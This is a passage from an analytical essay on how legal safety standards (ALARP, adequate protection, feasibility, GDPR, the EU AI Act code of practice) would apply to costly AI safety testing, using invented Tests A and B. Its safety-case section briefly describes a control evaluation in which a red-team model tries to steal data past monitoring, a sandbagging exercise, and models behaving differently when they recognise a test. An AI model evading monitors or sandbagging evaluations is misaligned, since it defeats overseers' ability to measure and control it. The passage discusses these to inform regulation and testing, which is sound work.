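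According to Lord Goff in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), a defendant has to address both the likelihood of the danger and the means of removing it, including their cost. The court weighs one against the other, so it is not enough to prove that a precaution was expensive.

The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for inspectors, points out that a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm is enough. The negligence claim over Test A failed because the test would have prevented only a third of the harms. Under a rule like section 40, a developer that skipped Test A would be guilty whether or not the test would have prevented a particular injury. However, its fine would go to the state, and the victims would still have to sue for compensation.

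### Good practice before arithmetic

Inspectors start with relevant good practice rather than a calculation. In HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), the regulator expects operators to follow such practice as a minimum. Good practice means the standards that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law, such as approved codes of practice, official guidance and some industry standards. An operator may do something different if the result is at least as safe.

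HSE warns its staff not to assume that a high standard is compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. So if Anthropic examines the internal activity of its models before release, that alone would not oblige every other developer to do the same. A regulator would first have to evaluate such audits and recognize them as good practice, and the experiments with planted faults give it reasons to hesitate.

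Following good practice may not be enough where the danger is great or the technology is new. For major chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (named after the regulations on major accident hazards) reduced the rest of the demonstration to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An operator answers the first by listing possible measures, and must then adopt every reasonable one unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

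An AI developer's list would contain the evaluations it considered but did not run, with its reasons. A developer that wrote such a list before release could hardly claim later that it lacked the money for a test it had rejected as useless.

The second question sometimes calls for a cost-benefit analysis. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's own checklist published by an association of pipeline operators, works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The draft values a life at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight one at £11,000:

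- deaths: 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,250
- serious injuries: 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £1,400
- slight injuries: 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £550

Removing the danger completely is therefore worth £8,200. Because the accident would be so severe, the operator multiplies this by a disproportion factor of up to 10, so it might have to spend about £82,000. The operator would have to justify using a smaller factor.

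The operator must also vary its assumptions to see whether the answer changes (a sensitivity analysis). Even if the answer holds, HSE's published principles do not let a cost-benefit analysis form the sole argument for an ALARP decision or undermine existing good practice. ONR adds that a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

### Test B at factors of 2, 3 and 10

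No court has decided how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE has no formula either, but its nuclear inspectors started from the ratios of cost to benefit that HSE gave in evidence to a 1980s public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. These were 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks to the public.

In the invented case, Test A costs $4 million and Test B another $15 million, and each prevents $6 million in expected harm. Test B costs 2.5 times its benefit. The table also includes a factor of 1, which gives the same answer as the Hand formula.

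| Disproportion factor | Most a developer must spend to prevent $6 million of harm | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 million | required | excused |
| 2 | $12 million | required | excused |
| 3 | $18 million | required | required |
| 10 | $60 million | required | required |

Even at a factor of 2, the excuse is fragile. UKOPA's draft notes that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. An operator that hasn't used the most cautious figures must exceed the disproportion factor by at least that margin to make a compelling case. Test B exceeds a factor of 2 by only a quarter, so the excuse would fail if the possible harm were $750 million instead of $600 million.

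The choice of factor depends on how high the risk was to begin with. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) proposed a benchmark that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the $600 million harm consists entirely of deaths, valued at $3 million each, that is 200 deaths. Their probability after Test A is still 2%, or 1 in 50, so if the model is in use for a year, the risk is a hundred times the benchmark.

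The appropriate factor would then be at least 10, so the developer would have to run Test B. But Test B would only lower the probability to 1 in 100, still far above the benchmark. A regulator that applied HSE's approach consistently would not allow the release until the developer found another way to reduce the risk. If the $600 million were money stolen from bank accounts, the benchmark would not apply, because HSE deals only with risks to people.

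The order in which a developer considers its tests can also affect which ones it must run. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular, told inspectors of hazardous installations to compare every option, and every combination of options, with the same baseline. For a developer that has run neither test, the two together cost about 1.6 times their benefit, so a regulator using a factor of 2 could require both. A developer that has already run Test A has only Test B left to consider, at a ratio of 2.5, and can skip it. It would be odd to treat the more careful developer more leniently on Test B, and the fact that Test A is good value seems a poor reason to run Test B. Assessing each test separately avoids this.

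### "Capacity to pay is not relevant"

ONR says it does not consider whether an operator can afford a safety measure, and that it holds all operators to the same standard, whatever their size or resources. Australian law uses a similar test and reaches the same result. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, writes in *How to determine what is reasonably practicable* (2013), "Capacity to pay is not relevant." A business that can't afford a necessary precaution "should not engage in the activity that gives rise to that risk".

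The claim made by the four-person team with the medicines chatbot therefore fails. Red-teaming by pharmacists would prevent harm worth far more than its cost, so the team's lack of money doesn't excuse skipping it. The team can raise more money, find a partner, or not release the chatbot.

ONR does accept that an operator may have problems with priorities and with "having the means to implement safety measures", and that these can sometimes count as part of the time or trouble a measure involves. A developer that has the money for a test but needs a year to find the few people able to run it might use this argument. It would explain a delay in testing better than it would explain a release before the tests were finished.

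Even when a precaution is grossly disproportionate, Safe Work Australia requires the operator to use a cheaper method instead, such as training and supervision where rebuilding a machine would cost too much. A developer excused from Test B might similarly have to limit the number of users, block certain requests or monitor the model more closely.

An operator may count lost profits as well as the price of the safety measure. But UKOPA's draft distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil left in the ground during a repair can still be extracted afterwards, so the company can count little more than the interest on the delayed income. If an eight-week evaluation only postponed $100 million of a developer's revenue, the cost at 5% interest would be about $770,000. Developers could reply that some sales would be lost rather than postponed, since competitors may overtake a model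 within months. They would then have to show how many sales the delay would lose, and subtract whatever the test saved them by preventing later repairs.

### Guidance under revision

HSE has withdrawn its circular for hazardous installations and its guidance for chemical sites. In June 2025, HSE (2025) announced a review of its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, and it now describes the earlier versions as historical. It added that it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

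The legal duty has not changed. In October 2025, ONR still gave the factors of 2, 3 and 10, as suggestions from the Sizewell inquiry rather than binding rules. Industry also still uses the method. In January 2026, the pipeline operators published a second edition of their guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), with new examples.

The test of gross disproportion may change. In Baker v. Quantum (2011), a Supreme Court judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a government-commissioned report, proposed asking whether a measure is proportionate to the level of risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) welcomed the proposal, which closely matched one that Nail's law firm had submitted.

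The UK government responded in March 2026 with *Building our nuclear nation*. Minhinick, a lawyer at the same firm, reports in a summary also titled *Building our nuclear nation* that the government accepted all of the report's recommendations in principle, though not always as proposed, and promised any necessary legislation before the end of 2027.

39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) questions describing caution as inefficiency in an industry where failure could be catastrophic. The effect of any new law would depend on how it words the test. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should roughly equal benefits, Test B would no longer be required at any level of risk, and ALARP would lead to much the same results as negligence law.

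### How AI safety cases make their argument

Several groups of researchers have worked out what a safety case for an AI model could look like. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would stop it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. For models much more capable than people, the developer might have to rely on the judgment of other AI systems it has reason to trust.

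The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways its model could contribute to a serious attack, such as by helping an amateur find a weakness in widely used software. For each one, it chooses tasks that any model dangerous in that way could complete. It then tests its model on these tasks, giving it good tools and enough attempts. If the model fails, the developer can argue that it lacks the dangerous ability.

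A skipped test leaves an obvious gap in a safety case. Suppose the developer has identified five routes to a serious attack and tested four. It may have good reasons not to pay for the fifth test, but they are not evidence that the model can't take the fifth route.

Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. Anthropic's tests no longer support one for known chemical and biological weapons, so for that danger it has to rely on safeguards. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a control argument for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak secret data. A red team builds a model that tries to steal the data in a copy of the working environment, while the developer uses its monitoring to try to stop the theft.

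The argument then depends on three further claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer is cautious when turning the results into a probability. A small budget threatens the first claim most directly, because a poorly funded red team may fail where a model trying to steal data would succeed. The sandbagging exercise at the UK AI Security Institute showed that a few weeks of effort may establish little.

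These proposals are mostly about whether a risk is below an acceptable level, and less about whether reducing it further would cost too much. A developer could use both standards by first showing that the risk is tolerable and then explaining why it has not reduced the risk further. Cost would be relevant only to the second part.

### Omitted safeguards and omitted evidence

ALARP developed around physical safeguards such as valves, walls and alarms. A blast wall protects the crew without anyone having to act, whereas a test protects people only if someone acts on the result. But unlike a wall, a test also lets the developer learn how large the risk is.

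If an operator leaves out a second blast wall because it would cost fifty times its benefit, the rest of the safety case is still valid. The operator knows roughly how much risk remains and can defend accepting it. But an operator that never tested the first wall can't show that the crew is safe or calculate what a second wall would be worth.

Most skipped evaluations are more like the untested wall. To prove that an evaluation's cost would have been grossly disproportionate to the harm it would have prevented, a developer has to estimate that harm, and often the evaluation itself was the best way to do so. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, the less it has tested, the harder it is for it to justify not testing further.

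British law makes a similar distinction for manufacturers. Section 6 of the 1974 act requires anyone who makes equipment for use at work to do "any necessary research" to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimize them. On the most natural reading, cost can limit how much a manufacturer must do to reduce a risk, but not its duty to look for risks. Courts would probably still not demand endless research, because the act requires only what is "necessary". It is also doubtful whether a language model counts as equipment.

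A developer that can't afford more evidence can make a narrower claim that its existing evidence supports, for instance that the medicines chatbot is safe enough to help pharmacists, who will check its answers, but not to advise patients directly. Or it can assume the worst about what it hasn't tested and add safeguards to match. Both options cost less than a large testing campaign but make the product less useful.

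### Where ALARP fits AI badly

The first difficulty with applying ALARP to AI is that nobody knows the probabilities well. If the estimated benefit of Test B could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the test would prevent between $2 million and $18 million of expected harm. At $2 million, the test costs 7.5 times its benefit, so a developer could skip it under a disproportion factor of 3. At $18 million, it costs less than its benefit, so even the Hand formula would require it.

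Other industries have this problem too. HSE's withdrawn circular accepted that an estimate of how often an accident happens can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It told inspectors to be cautious and require measures that look reasonable at first sight when the possible consequences are serious and the uncertainty is large. In such cases, an operator couldn't use a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure. Under this approach, the developer would have to run Test B.

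But nuclear engineers usually know how often pumps and valves fail, and can combine those figures into an estimate for a whole plant. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. If inspectors required another test for every uncertainty about AI, testing would never end. They would need some evidence that a proposed test can distinguish a risky model from an acceptable one before making a developer pay for it.

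The second difficulty is that good practice for AI is still new. HSE settles what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions and other groups, which takes time, while developers release new models every few months. For new technologies, HSE tells inspectors to apply whatever good practice exists and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. Inspectors must therefore rely mostly on this calculation, which is the weakest part of the method when the probabilities are so uncertain.

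A regulator could start by recognizing the $13,000 package of automated tests described earlier as good practice. Even without an agreed theory of AI risk, it is clear that developers should run these tests. Once the package was recognized, no developer could use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it. The regulator could add more expensive methods as evidence for them accumulated.

The third difficulty is that the developer may not act on the result. Suppose Test B costs $14 million to run, repairs cost another $1 million, and the developer would ignore the findings half the time. The test would then prevent only $3 million of expected harm at an average cost of $14.5 million. The ratio of cost to prevented harm would rise from 2.5 to almost 5, so a developer that ignores findings would have a better excuse for not testing than one that acts on them.

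A regulator can avoid this by assuming that the developer will make every reasonably practicable repair. The assumption is fair because failing to make such a repair would itself break the ALARP duty. It would also help if the developer committed in its safety case to a response to a bad result, such as delaying the release or switching off a feature. A test that cannot affect the release adds little to the safety case, even if the developer can easily afford it.

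### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

On September 2, 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Several organizations had spent years preparing a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. He said the work had become a paperwork exercise because of a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since the type had flown for decades.

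The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that this weakness is built into the method. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather engineers try to show how the system could fail. AI developers are particularly exposed to this bias, because a team that wants to release a model can stop testing after a clean result and investigate an alarming one until it finds an innocent explanation.

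Clymer and colleagues propose that someone also write a risk case, which argues that the model is dangerous, so that a regulator can compare it with the safety case. This would work best if its writers had access to the model and some money for their own tests. Another remedy is to make the developer report how likely each test was to catch the fault it was designed to find. A regulator who reads that a test would have missed the fault 59% of the time is less likely to treat a clean result as proof that the fault is absent.

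Safety cases can also encourage people to produce documents instead of improving safety. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes research on control rooms in which workers become very good at passing audits but lose touch with the plant. *Nuclear regulations in transition*, by the consultancy Adelard, defends regulation against the complaint that British nuclear operators build overly complex designs because they are too reluctant to challenge their regulator. It says Adelard has seen regulation work well, including in a case where the regulator did not accept a design. Neither Adelard, which specializes in safety cases, nor the companies that complain about the cost are neutral observers.

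Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them risk cases and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. He also wanted the people who run a system to write its case, rather than outside consultants. This advice would suit a small AI developer. If the medicines team spent $100,000 of its $150,000 on consultants to write a 400-page document, it would have little left for testing. It could instead spend most of the money on tests and write ten pages covering what the chatbot may be used for, which dangerous answers it tested for, how common a fault could be without the tests finding it, and which tests it left out.

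## Statutes that ignore cost and statutes that count a firm's means

Negligence law and ALARP both compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and neither gives much weight to what a particular firm can afford. Legislatures can choose a different rule. Some statutes set a minimum level of safety that firms must reach regardless of cost. Others require whatever an industry as a whole can manage, and a few consider the individual firm's resources. A legislature that wanted to regulate AI safety testing could borrow wording from these statutes, though they weren't written with AI models in mind.

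### Adequate protection at any cost

Section 182(a) of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that the use of nuclear material will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The section does not mention cost.

In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that let it order safety improvements at plants it had already licensed only if they increased protection substantially and the increase justified the cost. The NRC exempted changes needed for adequate protection, but its commentary suggested that it would still consider cost whenever it revised what adequate protection required. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court, arguing that the act never allowed the NRC to consider cost.

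The leading decision is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court struck down the rule but rejected the group's broader argument. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and then enforce it, "regardless of costs". But adequate protection does not mean absolute protection, and another section of the act allows the NRC to order improvements above the minimum, for which it may use a strict cost-benefit analysis.

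The NRC amended the rule in 1988 to exclude cost from consideration when the agency ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection. The same court upheld the amended rule, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

Suppose an AI regulator had the same powers and decided that adequate protection meant at most a 2% chance of the $600 million harm in the invented case. Both developers would have to run Test A, which lowers the chance from 3% to 2%, or reach 2% another way, such as limiting the number of users. The smaller developer's $3 million in assets would be irrelevant. Test B would reduce the risk more than required, and the regulator would probably not order it because it costs 2.5 times the harm it prevents. But if the regulator set the limit at 1%, both developers would have to run Test B too.

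The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the minimum the regulator chooses, and the judges acknowledged that the word "adequate" implies some discretion. A regulator that privately considered Test A too expensive could declare a 3% chance adequate, and it would be hard to prove that cost had influenced the decision.

It also matters which requirements the regulator counts as part of the minimum. Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner striking the plant. *The Sunset Rule* (NRC, 2026), which implements a presidential order, ends this requirement in April 2027 unless the agency extends it. When some people objected that safety would suffer, the NRC replied that it had never considered the requirement necessary for adequate protection, and that it was no longer clear whether the added safety justified the cost. It also cited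 better aviation security and other rules on aircraft hazards. An AI regulator that wanted to protect a test from later arguments about cost would have to make it part of the minimum from the start.

The NRC may soon rely more heavily on fixed limits. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that in July the agency proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard related to ALARP, while leaving the dose limits unchanged. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said designers were trying to hit a moving target because people disagree about what is reasonable. A fixed limit is more predictable, but a firm that already meets it has no legal reason to do better.

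### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) governs medical devices, which would probably include a chatbot that recommends doses to individual patients. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the regulation defines as reducing them "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The medicines team could therefore leave out a safeguard that asked so many questions that patients gave up. The definition has no similar exception for safeguards that cost too much.

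Earlier European directives used similar language, and people disagreed about whether it let manufacturers consider cost. In 2012 an annex to the European standard on risk management for devices said that it did not, and that manufacturers could not use the economic part of ALARP.

The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) disputed this. Its working group, drawn from industry and from the notified bodies that certify devices, pointed out that the preamble to one of the directives called for taking account of "technical and economical considerations". The group also worried that manufacturers would not know when to stop and that some patients could no longer afford devices. The European Commission did not accept the paper. Even the working group agreed that manufacturers must not trade safety against business interests.

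BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), advice from a British standards and certification body, confirms that the newer regulations, like the directives before them, all require manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible.

Taken literally, this would require both Test A and Test B, since each lowers the risk without making the model less useful. It would also require any further test that did the same. Testers can always run more prompts, so the word "possible" sets no limit on how much testing is required.

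In practice, the limit comes from what the field already does. Manufacturers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the European Union's companion regulation on diagnostic tests ties "as far as possible" to the state of the art in medicine. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group advised manufacturers to stop at the level set by recognized standards, where these exist. If a recognized standard for medical chatbots included red-teaming by pharmacists, the medicines team would need to spend the $400,000 or find an equally good method. Cost would still matter indirectly, because a test that hardly anyone can afford is unlikely to become the state of the art.

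### What a whole industry can afford

Breathing cotton dust for years can cause an irreversible and sometimes fatal lung disease. In the 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, limited the dust in textile mills. The textile industry sued, arguing that OSHA had to show that the limit's benefits were reasonable in relation to its costs.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to choose the standard for toxic materials that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers material damage to health over a working life. In American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court gave "feasible" its dictionary meaning, "capable of being done". The Court reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above every consideration except whether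 the protection was achievable. If a cost-benefit analysis favored a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic meter of air, but 500 was feasible, OSHA had to choose 500.

The decision came just after the Reagan administration had proposed that agencies such as OSHA rely on cost-benefit analysis. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the ruling raised serious doubts about that plan.

An OSHA exposure limit can be feasible for an industry even if some firms cannot afford to comply. The main authority is United Steelworkers v. Marshall (1980), which concerned airborne lead in workplaces. The D.C. Circuit (1991) explained the test when it reviewed OSHA's later work on the same limit. OSHA must show that the typical firm can probably meet the limit in most of its operations, if necessary with technology still in development. It must also show that the costs will probably not threaten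 the industry's existence or competitive structure, "even if it does portend disaster for some marginal firms".

To measure this, OSHA compared each industry's estimated yearly compliance cost with its sales to see how much prices would have to rise. If firms could not raise prices, OSHA compared the cost with their profits. OSHA bore the burden of proof, whereas under ALARP the operator bears it. The court rejected OSHA's finding for makers of brass and bronze ingots because the evidence was insufficient.

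Suppose the typical AI developer has $2 billion in yearly sales and releases one model a year. Test A would cost 0.2% of its sales, and both tests together about 1%. Neither expense would threaten the industry, so once the regulator had shown that the risk was significant, it could require both tests, even though Test B costs more than it is worth. The smaller developer could then not release its model and might have to close.

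A small developer would have a better argument if the regulator treated small developers as a separate part of the industry. OSHA did this for foundries that work with metals other than iron. It had lowered the general limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50, but decided that 50 was not economically feasible for foundries with fewer than 20 employees, and allowed them 75. The air in these foundries can therefore legally contain 50% more lead than the air in larger ones, although lead is just as harmful to their workers.

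An individual employer can also avoid a penalty by showing that it has reduced the lead in the air as far as is feasible. Its workers may then wear respirators to get the full protection that the limit is meant to provide. A developer that could not afford Test A might similarly have to restrict access to its model until the expected harm was as low as the test would have made it.

The act also allows temporary extensions for employers that cannot find the necessary experts or equipment in time, but lack of money is not a ground for one. Such an extension would help a developer that had the money for a test but could not hire anyone able to run it.

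OSHA was skeptical of employers who said they could not meet the lead limit, partly because most had never surveyed their plants to find the sources of the lead. Developers who have not run even the $13,000 package of automated tests deserve similar skepticism when they say reducing a risk is infeasible.

### What the individual firm can afford

Some statutes that mention cost offer little help to poor firms. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, taking into account "the costs of implementation". These words refer to the price of a security measure, not to the organization's wealth. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its guidance on almost identical words in Article 25 that it expects organizations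 to budget for compliance and does not accept inability to bear the cost as an excuse.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the organization also has to prove its security was adequate. The case arose after hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court added that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. If a law on AI testing used the wording of Article 32, the smaller developer could argue that Test A was not worth its price, but it would lose that argument, and it could not use its lack of money as a defense.

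The HIPAA Security Rule, the American rule on the security of electronic health records, requires a hospital or insurer choosing security measures to take into account its own "size, complexity, and capabilities", as well as the cost of the measures and the risk to patients' data. A clinic with two doctors can therefore use a simpler system than a hospital chain. But when the Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2003, it explained that cost was not meant to free anyone from the duty to have adequate security. Under a similar rule for AI, the smaller developer could replace Test A with cheaper tests if they were adequate. If no cheaper test were adequate, the developer would be in the same position as under the nuclear statute.

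The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to take proportionate steps against illegal content posted by their users. What is proportionate depends particularly on the provider's assessment of the risk, including how severe the harm could be, and on "the size and capacity of the provider". The act does not specify how much weight each factor deserves. If a law on AI testing used the same wording, the regulator would have to decide whether the 3% chance of a $600 million harm, a strong reason to require Test A, outweighed the developer's $3 million, a strong reason not to.

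Disability law helps a poor firm the most. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must make reasonable adjustments for a worker with a disability, such as hiring a sign-language interpreter for meetings, unless this would cause "undue hardship". The act defines that as "significant difficulty or expense", considered in light of the employer's financial resources and number of employees, among other factors. A corner shop might therefore be excused from hiring an interpreter that a national bank would have to provide.

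If a law on AI testing contained this exception, the smaller developer would almost certainly not have to run Test A, because the test costs more than everything it owns. But under the act, if a workplace belongs to a larger organization, that organization's resources count too. A restaurant that only pays a chain an annual fee to use its name, however, can rely on its own finances alone, according to guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act. So if the larger developer owned the smaller one, the relevant figure could be $10 billion in yearly revenue rather than $3 million in assets. If the smaller developer only paid a license fee for the larger one's model, probably only its own finances would count.

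Under the guidance, an employer also can't claim hardship if someone else, such as a state agency, will pay for the adjustment. If the cost is still too high, the employer must give the worker the option of paying the part that would cause the hardship. Similarly, an AI developer with $1 million to spend on a $4 million test might have to look for a partner to pay the other $3 million before claiming it could not afford the test.

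### Why the laws differ

The severity of the harm explains the statutes at the two extremes. A reactor accident can kill people and make land uninhabitable for decades, while a worker who does without an interpreter suffers an injustice that the employer can usually still correct. Severity explains little about the statutes in between. Cotton dust can kill, yet Congress limited workers' protection to what the industry could achieve. The European rule on devices has no exception for cost and covers cuts and needle pricks as well as fatal faults, though for those injuries it softens the wording to "as far as possible and appropriate".

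Nuclear law may be so strict because people who live near a reactor have usually not agreed to the risk. Textile workers were at least paid to work in the dust, though many had few other jobs to choose from. The rule on medical devices is also strict even though patients normally agree to treatment, probably because patients can't inspect a pacemaker, so their agreement is little evidence that it is safe. The same is true of people who use a chatbot, and most victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model would never have agreed to anything.

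Whether the activity has to continue better explains the difference between these statutes. Senator Peter Dominick warned that an early draft of the workplace safety act could "close every business in this nation" if applied literally, and Congress kept the word "feasible" partly to prevent that. A disability law that bankrupted employers would destroy the jobs it was meant to open up. Clinics have to keep records to treat patients safely. But the country can usually do without one more reactor, so the NRC can refuse a license to an applicant that can't afford adequate protection. This explanation is imperfect because the same minimum applies to reactors that people already depend on for electricity.

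By this reasoning, an AI developer that wants to release a new model is more like the applicant for a reactor license than the employer. Its users have managed without the model so far and can wait or use another one. The comparison is weaker for a model that a hospital already relies on, because withdrawing it could also hurt patients.

The last consideration is who else could pay. During the debate on the workplace safety act, Senator Ralph Yarborough accepted that consumers would pay higher prices and asked, "too expensive for whom?" Nuclear law goes further by letting the NRC require an applicant to show, before a plant opens, that it has the necessary funds. Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for the Env't v. NRC* (1986) describes a decision that allowed the agency to stop checking electric utilities individually. The NRC had concluded that they were financially qualified as a group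 because they were either regulated public utilities or able to set their own rates.

A small AI developer has no captive customers, but it may have investors, a larger partner or users willing to pay more. If they all decline to pay for a test that would prevent more harm than it costs, the people at risk would bear that harm without having been asked.

### A law that fits badly

The Online Safety Act doesn't fit this explanation. Parliament made a provider's size and capacity relevant, although one would expect a strict minimum for everyone on all three grounds. The illegal content the Act covers includes terrorist material and images of child sexual abuse, so the harm is severe, and nobody can fully undo it once images have spread. The children in them did not consent, and no particular website has to stay open.

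A plausible reason is that a website's size roughly indicates both how much harm it can do and how much it can spend. A forum with 500 members can't spread an image as widely as a platform with 50 million. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the act, recommends some measures only for services with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. But it recommends that file-sharing services of any size scan for known images of child abuse if they have a high risk of hosting them, because even a small service can distribute many such images.

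For AI models, the developer's size is a much poorer guide to the harm. The two developers in the invented case differ only in how much money they have. A legislature that copied the words "size and capacity" into a law on AI testing might excuse the smaller developer on the assumption that a small firm can do little damage. It could avoid this by basing the required tests on what a model can do and how many people will be able to use it.

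## What AI laws ask of large and small developers

The European Union, California and New York have written laws specifically for advanced AI models. The European law requires developers to test their most capable models, while the two American laws mostly require them to disclose how they assess risk. Under all three laws, whether a developer is covered depends on the computing power used to train its model. Under the American laws, it also depends on the developer's revenue.

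### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These models are about as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardized methods "reflecting the state of the art" and to carry out and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. The article makes no exception for cost.

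*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how a developer can fulfill this duty. The code is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

The code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available, so the code can require more than the industry has agreed on. This is a more demanding standard than HSE's, which relies on recognized good practice. If interpretability audits at the leading developers began to catch faults that other tests miss, the code could require other developers to run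 such audits too.

A developer may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. That is hard to do with test runs alone, because they can only put an upper limit on how common a harm might be.

### Evaluators' time, computing power and staff

The code is unusually specific about the resources that evaluators need. They must have enough time to design, run and analyze their tests, and the code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Their computing budget must cover long, parallel and repeated runs. They also need enough staff, and engineers who can fix bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, the developer must give them access to the model's internal activity.

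The code sets no minimum budget, but it requires more effort when the danger is greater. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. For the separate purpose of protecting models from theft, the code describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Matching such attackers would take a large share of the smaller developer's $3 million in the invented case.

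Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer may go without them if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A lack of money doesn't qualify a developer for this exception. A developer also can't justify giving its evaluators less time than they need by pointing to a rival's launch in three weeks.

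Under the code, a developer may release a model only after judging the model's risks acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests might have missed. Technical infeasibility can therefore excuse a developer from running a test, but not from meeting this requirement. If the remaining uncertainty is too great, the developer has to restrict the model or withhold it.

It is unclear whether the code lets a developer skip a test because its cost is disproportionate. Samwald and colleagues write that assessment should be proportionate to the risk, so a developer can do less when the risk is lower. But they don't provide for weighing the cost of a test against the harm it would prevent, as the Hand formula and ALARP do. If Test B were part of the state of the art, a developer would probably have to run it, even though it costs 2.5 times the harm it prevents.

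### Reusing results, and relief for smaller firms

A developer can save money if its new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the full assessment. The code calls the older model a safe reference model. To rely on it, the developer must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor improvements that don't materially raise the risk.
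- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

The new model then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk, and the developer doesn't have to repeat assessments that are still valid. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

This helps a large company that releases a smaller version of its own tested model. It is less useful to a firm that builds on someone else's model, because the firm needs all the information that a full assessment of the original would require. Downloading the weights is not enough if the original developer keeps its training data and safeguards secret.

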